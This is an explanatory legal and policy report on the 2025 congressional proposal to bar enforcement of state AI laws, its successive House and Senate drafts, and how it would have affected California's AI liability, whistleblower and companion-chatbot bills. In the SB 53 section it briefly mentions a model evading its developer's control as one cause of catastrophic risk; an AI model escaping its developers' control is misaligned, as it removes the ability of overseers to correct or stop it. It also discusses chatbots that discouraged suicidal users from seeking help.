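# The proposed 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws and California's AI liability bills

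## What the moratorium would have prohibited

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Senate Republicans redrafted the provision several times in June, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The drafts differed in what a state would have had to give up and what it could have lost by refusing.

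Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, pointed out in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025) that the 2023–2024 Congress passed no AI bills. The next Congress had passed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent. Frazier and Thierer (2025) reported in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that more than 1,000 AI bills were introduced in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority in the states. That figure overstates the burden on companies, since most bills die. The Center for American Progress cited a tracker of broad AI laws for private organizations that listed only five enactments. Technology companies and their trade groups still complained of a "patchwork" of state rules and asked the federal government to override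 them.

The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws through preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over state law, and Congress can expressly preempt state rules by naming what states may no longer do. It usually sets federal rules at the same time, as with drug labeling. The moratorium would have been an unusual form of express preemption because it would have temporarily banned states from enforcing their AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. Frazier and Thierer, who favored the idea, found a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce and created no federal tax. But that Act dealt with one narrow burden, while the 2025 proposal covered nearly every kind of rule a state might write for AI.

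Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and ending debate on an ordinary bill usually takes 60 votes. They therefore put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority after limited debate. Such bills are subject to the Byrd rule, section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, which bars "extraneous" matter. A provision violates the rule if it has no effect on spending or revenue, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to a policy aim. Any senator can object, the presiding officer decides the objection on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

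The moratorium had to be attached to federal spending. The House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). The connection was weak, because a federal department can buy new software whether or not a state enforces its AI laws.

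### The House text

For ten years from enactment, section 43201(c) would have barred any "State or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing a law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the ban in full. Political subdivisions include cities and counties, so the ban would have applied to municipal ordinances as well as state statutes. Federal agencies would have kept their existing powers.

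The moratorium would have barred states from "enforcing" their AI laws until 2035, but legislatures could still have passed new ones, and existing ones would have stayed on the books. DLA Piper noted that it was unclear whether a state could, once the ten years were over, pursue breaches committed during them. The clause also did not address private rights of action, which are statutory rights that let an injured person sue without waiting for an official. Later litigation would have had to settle whether a court hearing such a suit was "enforcing" state law on the state's behalf.

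The moratorium's definitions were broad. The drafters took the definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." An AI system was any tool, hardware or data system that ran on AI "in whole or in part," so one AI component was enough. An automated decision system did not have to use AI at all. A process built on "statistical modeling" or "data analytics" qualified if it produced a simple result, such as a score or a category, that would take the place of a person's decision or "materially influence" it. A credit score from an ordinary regression fits that description. Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, warned that the same definition in the Senate draft could block state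 oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

The interstate-commerce wording did little to narrow the moratorium, because almost all commercial AI products cross state lines. It might have exempted rules for a system that a state agency built and used only internally.

The moratorium's exceptions would have let states enforce laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or speed its adoption by streamlining permits, zoning and procurement. States could also have charged reasonable, cost-based fees that applied equally to comparable systems without AI.

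The exception for generally applicable laws mattered most. The House text would have barred states from imposing certain requirements on AI, including rules on design, performance, data handling, record-keeping, taxes and "civil liability," unless federal law imposed them or a general law imposed them "in the same manner" on other systems with "comparable functions." Juries could still have applied ordinary negligence law to a chatbot maker as to any other manufacturer, but states could not have enforced a statute creating a special ground of liability for AI developers. The same distinction would have applied to privacy law. Frazier and Thierer expected general privacy statutes to remain enforceable, but not clauses aimed at AI. Cantwell's staff counted 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of automated profiling and expected those clauses to become unenforceable.

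A drafting problem could have nullified the exception. The House text joined the purpose test, the requirements test and the fee test with "and." Read literally, it required a law to pass all three, and hardly any consumer protection statute has the primary purpose of helping companies deploy AI. Frazier and Thierer treated the tests as alternatives, which is surely what the sponsors meant. Obernolte told a House hearing that states would remain free to apply fraud and deception laws that did not target AI.

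The last exception saved any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty." A state could perhaps have kept an AI rule enforceable by making its violation a misdemeanor. The version that the Energy and Commerce Committee approved on May 14 did not contain this exception. It barred enforcement of any law "regulating" AI, without the words "limiting" and "restricting" or the reference to interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The House passed the amended text on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

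### The Senate versions

On June 5 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that moved the moratorium into the statute governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). BEAD is a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend broadband. The $500 million would now go to BEAD, and states could spend it on AI infrastructure. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) quotes a new subsection (p), under which "no amounts made available to carry out this section may be obligated" (legally committed) to a state that was "not in compliance with subsection (q)," which was the moratorium.

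Subsection (q) provided that "no eligible entity" may enforce its AI laws, and every state is an eligible entity under the BEAD statute whether or not it takes new money. The Center for American Progress concluded that a state could not avoid the ban by declining the grant, and the wording supports that reading. Subsection (p) added a financial penalty. The Senate Commerce Committee majority's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section* nevertheless presented the moratorium as a condition on funding.

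The draft also changed the exceptions. It no longer required general laws to treat AI "in the same manner" as comparable systems, and it gave "a body of common law" as an example of a general law, which better protected judge-made negligence doctrine. But it dropped the exception for criminal penalties. A state crime aimed specifically at AI-generated abuse images, which the House bill would have allowed, would now have had to qualify as a generally applicable law.

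A ban that bound every state regardless of funding was easy to challenge under the Byrd rule. Cruz's office revised the provision, and on June 21 the parliamentarian found that it complied, CFO Dive reported. The revised version called the moratorium a "temporary pause" but kept it at ten years. It also set aside $25 million of the $500 million for bulk purchasing contracts for AI infrastructure. People familiar with the review told Axios (2025) that this had helped the provision survive.

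The text Cruz published on June 25 narrowed the trigger. The pause would bind only a state "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after enactment, as quoted in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an article from the Center for American Progress. Within a day, the parliamentarian told Cruz that this version might break the rules after all and advised a rewrite, according to a Bloomberg report that the Center cites. Another draft followed on June 27, and the parliamentarian cleared it. Cruz then declared the issue "settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

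In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, disagreed. They accepted that a promise not to enforce AI laws could be a valid condition of a grant, but objected that companies could probably enforce the promise too. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court had let airlines sue under similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company might likewise have asked a federal court to block a state law or raised the moratorium as a defense. Arnold and Bullock argued that a right for outsiders to the grant cannot be a necessary term of the spending. Such a right would also have made the pause harder to escape in practice, since a sympathetic Commerce Department could not have waived it.

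The last version was an amendment that Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to on June 29. Blackburn wanted to protect child safety laws and her state's ELVIS Act, which guards performers' voices and likenesses against AI imitation. The amendment cut the pause to five years and listed examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

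The list of exemptions ended with a condition that these be laws that "may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models and systems, so as "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that this condition probably undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act, for example, falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate nearly by definition. They rejected the reading that the condition applied only to the last item in the list, the common law, partly because a comma precedes the condition and partly because common law is the item least likely to single out AI. Cantwell's release omits the comma, but the second argument doesn't depend on it.

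Cantwell went further and said that states, parents and school districts would have to prove that there was no undue burden. The quoted clause does not assign the burden of proof, though companies would have litigated the point. Blackburn abandoned the deal within two days, and Cruz's amendment never came to a vote.

| Version | Duration | Trigger | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
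| House-passed, May 22 | 10 years | Automatic for all states | Laws that facilitate AI; general laws that treat AI like comparable systems; criminal penalties | None stated; state AI laws become unenforceable |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | Presented as a BEAD condition, but worded to bind all states | Laws that facilitate AI; general laws, including common law | Loss of BEAD money, on top of the ban |
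| Senate, June 25 | 10 years | Receiving BEAD money obligated after enactment | As on June 5 | Loss of BEAD money; how much was in dispute |
| Cruz-Blackburn, June 29 | 5 years | Receiving BEAD money | Adds child safety, likeness and deception laws, if no "undue or disproportionate burden" | As on June 25, still in dispute |

### How much broadband money was at risk

Once the pause was tied to funding, its reach depended on which funding counted. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, Cruz said the pause applied "If - and only if" a state chose to take part of the new $500 million. With $25 million reserved for purchasing contracts, an equal split of the rest among fifty states would have given each less than $10 million, an amount many could have turned down.

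Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the whole $42.45 billion was at risk, and her memo used Utah as an example. The federal government had already committed $317 million in BEAD funds to Utah, but the state had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. Subsection (p) covered money obligated for spending by "any other subgrantee," which would include those companies. Utah also had a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, before Utah could pay anyone to lay cable, it would have had to certify that it was not enforcing that law, even if it never asked for any of the new money. The Commerce Department could also have withdrawn the $317 million and awarded it again with the pause as a condition.

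Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, took a position between those of the two senators. They read subsection (p) as applying only to new money, but the clause on withdrawing grants let the department "deobligate" any funds awarded to a state that was out of compliance, regardless of when the money had come or from which appropriation. A state that accepted even a small share of the $500 million and then broke the pause by accident could have lost its entire broadband allocation. A state that refused the new money was safer, but if the department took back its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the pause would have applied to any replacement grant.

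This seems the best account of the June 25 text, with one reservation. Subsection (p) opens with "On and after the date of enactment," which more naturally refers to when money is obligated than to when Congress provided it, and that helps Cantwell's argument about subgrantees. Cruz's argument was strongest for a state that accepted no new money, because subsection (q) did not bind such a state and it could hardly be out of compliance.

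The Commerce Department's leverage may have mattered more than the bill's wording, because the department still held most of the BEAD money pending approval of each state's final plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws," which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary program worth a few million dollars to each state. The Center for American Progress judged that the June 27 redraft fixed nearly all of the problems it had found. On June 30, Arnold and Bullock still thought existing funds were at risk, and Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that the two senators repeated their positions that day, after voting on amendments had begun.

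## How it would have affected California's liability, whistleblower and chatbot bills

While Congress debated the moratorium, California's legislature was considering several AI bills that relied on civil lawsuits. Bills that create or limit a right to sue go to the judiciary committee of each house. Committee staff analyze existing law and the arguments on each side, and members vote on whether to advance the bill. A bill may also need approval from a subject committee, such as the Assembly's privacy committee, and from the appropriations committee if it costs money. If the full house passes the bill, the other house repeats the process. The first house must accept any changes the second house made before the governor can sign or veto the bill.

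No court ever interpreted the moratorium, so the effects on particular California bills described here are inferences from its wording, except those attributed to a named analyst.

### AB 316 and the claim that the AI acted alone

AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI had autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites a Canadian case as an example. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

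California negligence law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Defendants usually aren't liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen. AB 316 left these elements in place, and the dispute was over whether it changed how they worked.

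TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that AB 316 would shut out evidence about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risk making companies liable without fault. The Assembly committee's staff replied that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and removed only a theoretical defense that no California defendant appeared to have used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) likewise concluded that defendants could still present evidence to rebut the plaintiff's case.

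The Assembly analysis also quotes a different view from the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which expected defendants to argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose." The two positions are hard to reconcile. If an operator may still prove that no careful company could have foreseen what its system did, AB 316 restricts little more than how the defense is worded. If the operator may not, the bill makes companies pay for some harms that they would not have to pay for under ordinary negligence law.

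Whether AB 316 changed existing law would have mattered under the House text, which spared general laws but not liability rules written for AI. Krell could have argued that the bill imposed no new requirement, since a carmaker cannot escape liability by blaming the car. But that argument fails where a plaintiff would have lost without AB 316. In those cases the bill is a liability rule that applies only to AI, and the House text would probably have made it unenforceable, leaving it in force mainly where the plaintiff would have won anyway. If the exceptions were read literally, a law had to pass every test, and AB 316 would have failed outright because its purpose was not to help companies deploy AI.

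The Senate's June 5 draft protected common law, which would have helped an injured person's underlying negligence claim but not a statute written for AI. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had passed AB 316 12 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### SB 813 and reduced liability for certified AI

By contrast, SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have limited liability. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. In the original bill, certification was a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

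The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates what this could have meant with a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Committee staff saw the same problem if a certified companion chatbot encouraged suicide. They also doubted that certifiers would be independent, since they would compete for developers' business and could attract it with lower standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

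McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with contrary evidence, and unlike the defense, it did not cover companies that only used the system.

The original version of SB 813 fits the House exception for laws that "remove legal impediments" to AI fairly well. The threat of negligence suits is a legal impediment to deployment, and the bill removed it for developers who volunteered for certification. It is less clear that the amended bill fits, because a presumption that contrary evidence can overcome removes much less of that threat, and McNerney described the bill's aim as setting strong, workable safety standards. Frazier and Thierer thought it unclear whether the moratorium would have applied to voluntary schemes.

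Under the moratorium, California could have reduced an AI developer's liability below the ordinary level, but could not have enforced a special rule that increased it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed SB 813, which was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee in June 2025 and did not become law that year.

### SB 53 and AI whistleblowers

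For the first half of 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, now known as a transparency law, dealt with whistleblowers and public computing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the April version. It covered developers that had used at least $100 million worth of computing power to train a foundation model, a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks. It would have barred them from silencing or punishing an employee who reported a "critical risk" to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate.

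A critical risk was a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from one of four causes, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An employee who sued for retaliation had to show that their report was a contributing factor in the developer's action against them. The developer then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

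California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 1, 2025 that this was not enough (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2025). He said the risks were so new that few rules covered them, so an engineer who found that a model could help someone make a pathogen might have nothing illegal to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan agreed that the public should hear of such a danger before anyone broke the law, but she questioned why a hundred people had to be at risk.

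The committee heard SB 53 on the day the US Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium. Wiener began by congratulating the bill's sponsors on their "key role" in that defeat, and described the moratorium as an attempt to get rid of all state regulation of AI. The committee then passed the bill 12–0.

Section 1102.5 would have easily survived the House text because it applies to every employer. SB 53 applied only to AI developers, so it could not have qualified as a general law. Wiener's best argument would have been that its ban on retaliating against employees regulated the employer rather than AI. In *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery expected courts to lean towards a narrow interpretation of the moratorium because it would displace state law. Under that interpretation, the retaliation ban had a fair chance of surviving.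 CalCompute, the public computing cluster, had a better chance because providing computers to researchers does not restrict anyone's AI.

Section 1102.5 might have given some protection to employees who reported breaches of state AI laws during the moratorium, even though the state could not have penalized the breaches themselves. The moratorium would not have repealed those laws, so an employee who reported a breach would still have been reporting a violation of law.

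Wiener's July 8 amendments made the bill much more exposed to preemption. The near-final text, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also required all developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Penalties could reach $1 million. These rules govern how companies develop and release AI, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that a court would probably not consider the enacted SB 53 "generally applicable."

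The amendments also lowered the casualty threshold in the whistleblower protections from 100 people to 50, but limited those protections to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53's new publishing and reporting duties partly offset this limit, because any employee who exposed a developer's failure to meet them could rely on section 1102.5. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

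### SB 243 and other chatbot bills

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, regulated companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs through a continuing, human-like relationship. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) analyzes the July version of the bill, which required operators to tell users at the start of every conversation, and every three hours after that, that the chatbot was not human. Operators also needed a protocol for responding to suicidal users, including a referral to a crisis line. They had to submit to independent audits and take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use.

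The bill gave a private right of action to people who had suffered an "injury in fact," meaning concrete harm. A successful plaintiff could recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus attorney's fees, and could obtain a court order to stop the violation. Committee staff explained that a missing disclosure alone would not support a suit. A suit could succeed if the operator failed to provide a crisis referral and the user then suffered a mental health episode.

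SB 243 was the bill most clearly within the House ban. It applied to AI by definition, imposed duties on how chatbots operated, and carried no criminal penalty that might have exempted it. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Cantwell (2025) similarly expected the moratorium to block private suits by people depicted in AI-generated sexual images but leave criminal penalties in force.

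The Cruz-Blackburn amendment exempted child online safety laws, which would have given Padilla a better argument that SB 243 would survive. But the bill's suicide protocol covered adults as well as children, and nearly all the burden of a chatbot law falls on AI, so the bill would probably not have qualified for the exemption under the amendment's condition about disproportionate burdens.

Padilla's bill passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee by 9 votes to 1, and later amendments narrowed it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) shows that the final version dropped the audits and the rule on rewards, and required reminders every three hours only for users the operator knew were minors. It kept the private right of action and delayed annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 1, 2027. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, according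 to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

Newsom vetoed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 the same day. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably cause harms such as encouraging self-harm, and Newsom feared that it would amount to a ban on minors using them. AB 1064 dealt only with child safety, so the Cruz-Blackburn exemption would have fit it better than it fit SB 243, but the condition about burdens would still have applied. Legislators returned to chatbots in 2026 with SB 300, SB 1119 and AB 2023. Any duty in those bills that applied only to chatbots would have failed the House test for the same reason SB 243 would have.

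### A lawsuit in 2027

Suppose the House text had become law in July 2025 and California had enacted AB 316 and SB 243 anyway. In 2027 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sue the operator of a companion chatbot. They bring a negligence claim and a claim under SB 243, alleging that the chatbot discouraged their child from seeking help and never mentioned a crisis line. The operator answers that the model produced the messages by itself and that nobody at the company wrote or intended them.

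The negligence claim should survive, though the operator would contest it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned paper opposing the moratorium, argued that even ordinary wrongful-death suits would be blocked. The exception for general laws relied on a comparison with non-AI systems that had "comparable functions," and the paper argued that no such systems exist because the definition of AI covers nearly all modern software. Frazier and Thierer disagreed, writing that product defect law and common-law remedies, among others, would remain.

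Frazier and Thierer have the better argument on negligence, because comparable systems do exist. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, held conversations by matching patterns in what users typed, and a company that carelessly offered such a program to suicidal teenagers would face the same duty of care. The objection is stronger for AI that replaces a human professional, such as a system that diagnoses patients, because there may be no older software to compare it with.

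The SB 243 claim depends on whether a private lawsuit counts as enforcement by a "State." The parents would argue that they are not the state and no official has acted. The operator would reply that a court order to pay damages under a state statute is an exercise of state power. The Supreme Court addressed a similar question in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995). Under federal law, states could not "enact or enforce" laws relating to airline prices, routes or services, and customers had sued the airline over changes to its frequent flyer program. The Court blocked their claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute but allowed their contract claims, because those enforced the airline's own promises rather than state policy.

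The House text used "enforce" without "enact," so the parents could have argued that Congress meant only to restrain officials. But the text also listed "civil liability" among the requirements states could not impose on AI, and most civil liability arises in private suits, so a court would probably have dismissed the SB 243 claim.

The parents might then have tried to use SB 243 to support their negligence claim instead. California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety statute. The operator would have had a good objection here, because the presumption would in effect have imposed a chatbot-specific duty. The parents could still have called experts to testify that careful operators refer suicidal users to crisis lines.

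AB 316 would probably have been unavailable as well, so the operator could have argued that the chatbot acted autonomously. On its own, that argument would probably have failed, as it did for Air Canada. A better defense would have been that the messages were unforeseeable, but by 2027 that would have been difficult to argue too. In 2024 the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer sued the chatbot company Character.AI over his suicide, and the case received national news coverage. Other operators could hardly claim that they were unaware of such a danger.

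| Part of the case | House text | Senate, June 5 | Cruz-Blackburn, if California took the broadband money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Survives, after a dispute over "comparable functions" | Survives more easily; common law is named as protected | Survives; negligence law does not single out AI |
| SB 243 claim | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Arguable as child safety, but probably blocked by the burden condition |
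| AB 316's bar on blaming the AI | Probably blocked wherever it would change the result | Same | Same |

Without the SB 243 claim, the parents could still have sought damages for negligence, because SB 243's remedies added to those under other laws. Negligence law compensates actual losses, which in a death usually far exceed $1,000. The parents' greater loss would have been attorney's fees, which can decide whether a family is able to sue, and a statutory duty that spared them from proving what a careful operator would have done. A user with smaller losses might have had no practical remedy.

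Because the Senate removed the moratorium, the parents could bring both claims in 2027 and rely on AB 316, unless a later federal measure displaces the California laws first.

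## The arguments, California's response and the Senate vote

Supporters of the moratorium argued that separate AI rules in fifty states would burden startups and help China catch up with the United States. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the provision, and Obernolte and Cruz became its main advocates. Google called it "an important first step," according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Venture capital firms also supported it, as did Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, a year after signing the first broad state law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems.

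### The patchwork and small firms

Obernolte told the House committee that it was "nonsensical" to spend $500 million on AI for federal agencies while "1,000 different pending bills" could become state law. He said no agency working in every state could comply with them all. But the Supremacy Clause already prevents states from regulating federal agencies' operations without Congress's consent.

Private companies have no such immunity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with fifty sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). States passed more than 130 AI laws in 2024, including 22 in California, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*.

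A startup might not be able to afford to track those laws, though OpenAI could. The American Innovators Network, a startup group whose statement the Senate Commerce Committee circulated, called compliance on "a paper-thin budget" a complete barrier to entry. Frazier and Thierer pointed to reporting and audit rules then pending in New York and Illinois. They granted that two such laws might not seem onerous, but expected the costs to add up for smaller labs.

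States can meet much of this objection by exempting small firms. California did so in SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers. SB 243 has no size threshold, so even a two-person company offering a companion chatbot needs a suicide protocol. This is a burden for small firms, but a suicidal user is in the same danger whatever the size of the company.

State officials also doubted that their laws would conflict much. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter that Attorney General Rob Bonta and five other attorneys general also signed, called fears of a patchwork of state laws "overstated" because states copy one another. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and all fifty states now have similar laws. But the last state didn't pass its law until 2018, so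 companies spent sixteen years adjusting to new versions.

### China and the internet precedent

Cruz made the case about China when he opened a hearing on May 8, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said the American economy was almost the same size as Europe's in 1993 and was now more than 50 percent larger. He credited the shale boom and a technology industry that Washington had regulated lightly. Obernolte told his own committee that a patchwork was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI."

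Cruz's comparison is an argument against heavy regulation, not for uniform regulation. Many of the rules he disliked applied across the whole European Union, and American companies built their lead in AI while states were free to regulate them. California had passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state, and by its legislators' count it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Most of those laws were too recent to have influenced where companies settled, so this doesn't prove that state regulation is harmless. Still, the moratorium's supporters offered little evidence that it had harmed competitiveness.

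Americans for Tax Reform (ATR), an anti-tax group, argued that AI is "plainly interstate commerce" and that Congress should preempt state rules as it had preempted internet taxes. Nearly all commercial AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. But Congress can use that power without preempting every state rule. In the federal health privacy law, for example, it set a national minimum and let states add stronger protections.

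The moratorium's supporters favored the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. Cruz described it as a ten-year moratorium, but Congress first set the ban at three years, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The act also let states that already taxed internet access continue for a time, whereas the AI moratorium would have suspended existing laws along with new ones.

The tax ban was also much narrower. Online shops still had to obey state laws on fraud, privacy and product safety, including those written specifically for the internet, while the AI moratorium would have removed state rules written specifically for AI. Frazier and Thierer also cited the Airline Deregulation Act, but a federal agency continued to regulate aircraft safety after that law passed, and AI had no equivalent regulator.

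Obernolte agreed that AI needed federal rules. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," he said, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Trade groups said the moratorium would give Congress time to write a national standard. This was the weakest part of the supporters' case, because nothing in the text obliged Congress to write one, and companies already free of state rules would have had much less reason to ask for federal ones.

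### California's letters to Congress

The California Privacy Protection Agency warned Congress in a May 12 letter that the moratorium could take away rights people already had, The Markup reported. On May 16 a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general, including Bonta and Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, wrote that it was "irresponsible" to halt state action while Congress failed to act. The Republican signatures made it harder to present the dispute as Congress against liberal states, as the conservative Club for Growth did when it complained about California and Colorado.

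On May 20, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and 34 other California legislators, three of the 35 Republicans, wrote to the leaders of the House and to the state's members of Congress. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also signed. *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, from Bauer-Kahan's office, lists the harms to children that worried the legislators: AI-generated sexual abuse material, fake nude images of minors circulating in schools, chatbots forming inappropriate relationships with children, and algorithms showing young people violent pornography.

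Two days later, the House passed the version that exempted criminal penalties, which addressed part of the complaint about sexual images. The chatbot example remained valid because SB 243 carried no criminal penalty.

The legislators in Bauer-Kahan's group also conceded "the undesirability of a 'patchwork' of disparate state regulations" and asked for targeted federal rules on high-risk systems. This put them quite close to Obernolte on what form regulation should eventually take. They disagreed about whether, until Congress acted, residents should go without AI-specific state protections, as Obernolte wanted, or companies should go without uniform rules, as the legislators wanted. Bonta and the privacy agency later conceded much less than the legislators had.

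California Democrats in the US House wrote to Senate leaders on June 5 (Office of Representative Matsui, 2025). They rejected the idea that safeguards hold back innovation and argued that rules help companies by giving customers reasons to trust AI. One of their examples was a California law requiring health providers to disclose when they use AI to communicate with patients. Cruz released his broadband version the same day, so their objections concerned the House text.

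Bonta's letter with the privacy agency, dated June 23, addressed the Senate draft. The other signatories were the attorneys general of Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont, all Democrats. They objected equally to direct preemption and to a condition on federal grants. California's voters had instructed the agency to write rules letting consumers opt out of automated decisions, and the signatories expected the moratorium to undermine that work. They also warned of a "regulatory vacuum." Frazier and Thierer had argued that there would be no vacuum because general privacy laws would survive. Those laws would have covered a stolen medical record, but they would not have given a job applicant the right to opt out of a hiring decision made by software.

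### Was the ban unconstitutional?

Bauer-Kahan's group called the moratorium "likely unconstitutional" and cited *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which New Jersey wanted to legalize sports betting but a 1992 federal law prohibited states from authorizing it. The Supreme Court had already held that Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law, and in *Murphy* it held that Congress cannot order one not to pass a law either. The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies directly, and the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. When Congress issues orders to state legislators instead, voters may also blame the wrong officials for the result.

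Like the betting law, the moratorium was worded as a prohibition on states, but so are most express preemption clauses, and the Court took care in *Murphy* not to endanger them. It said that a preemption clause is valid if it rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private actors. Its example was the Airline Deregulation Act, which is worded as a command to states but gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. The ban on authorizing sports betting, by contrast, gave private businesses no right and placed no duty on them.

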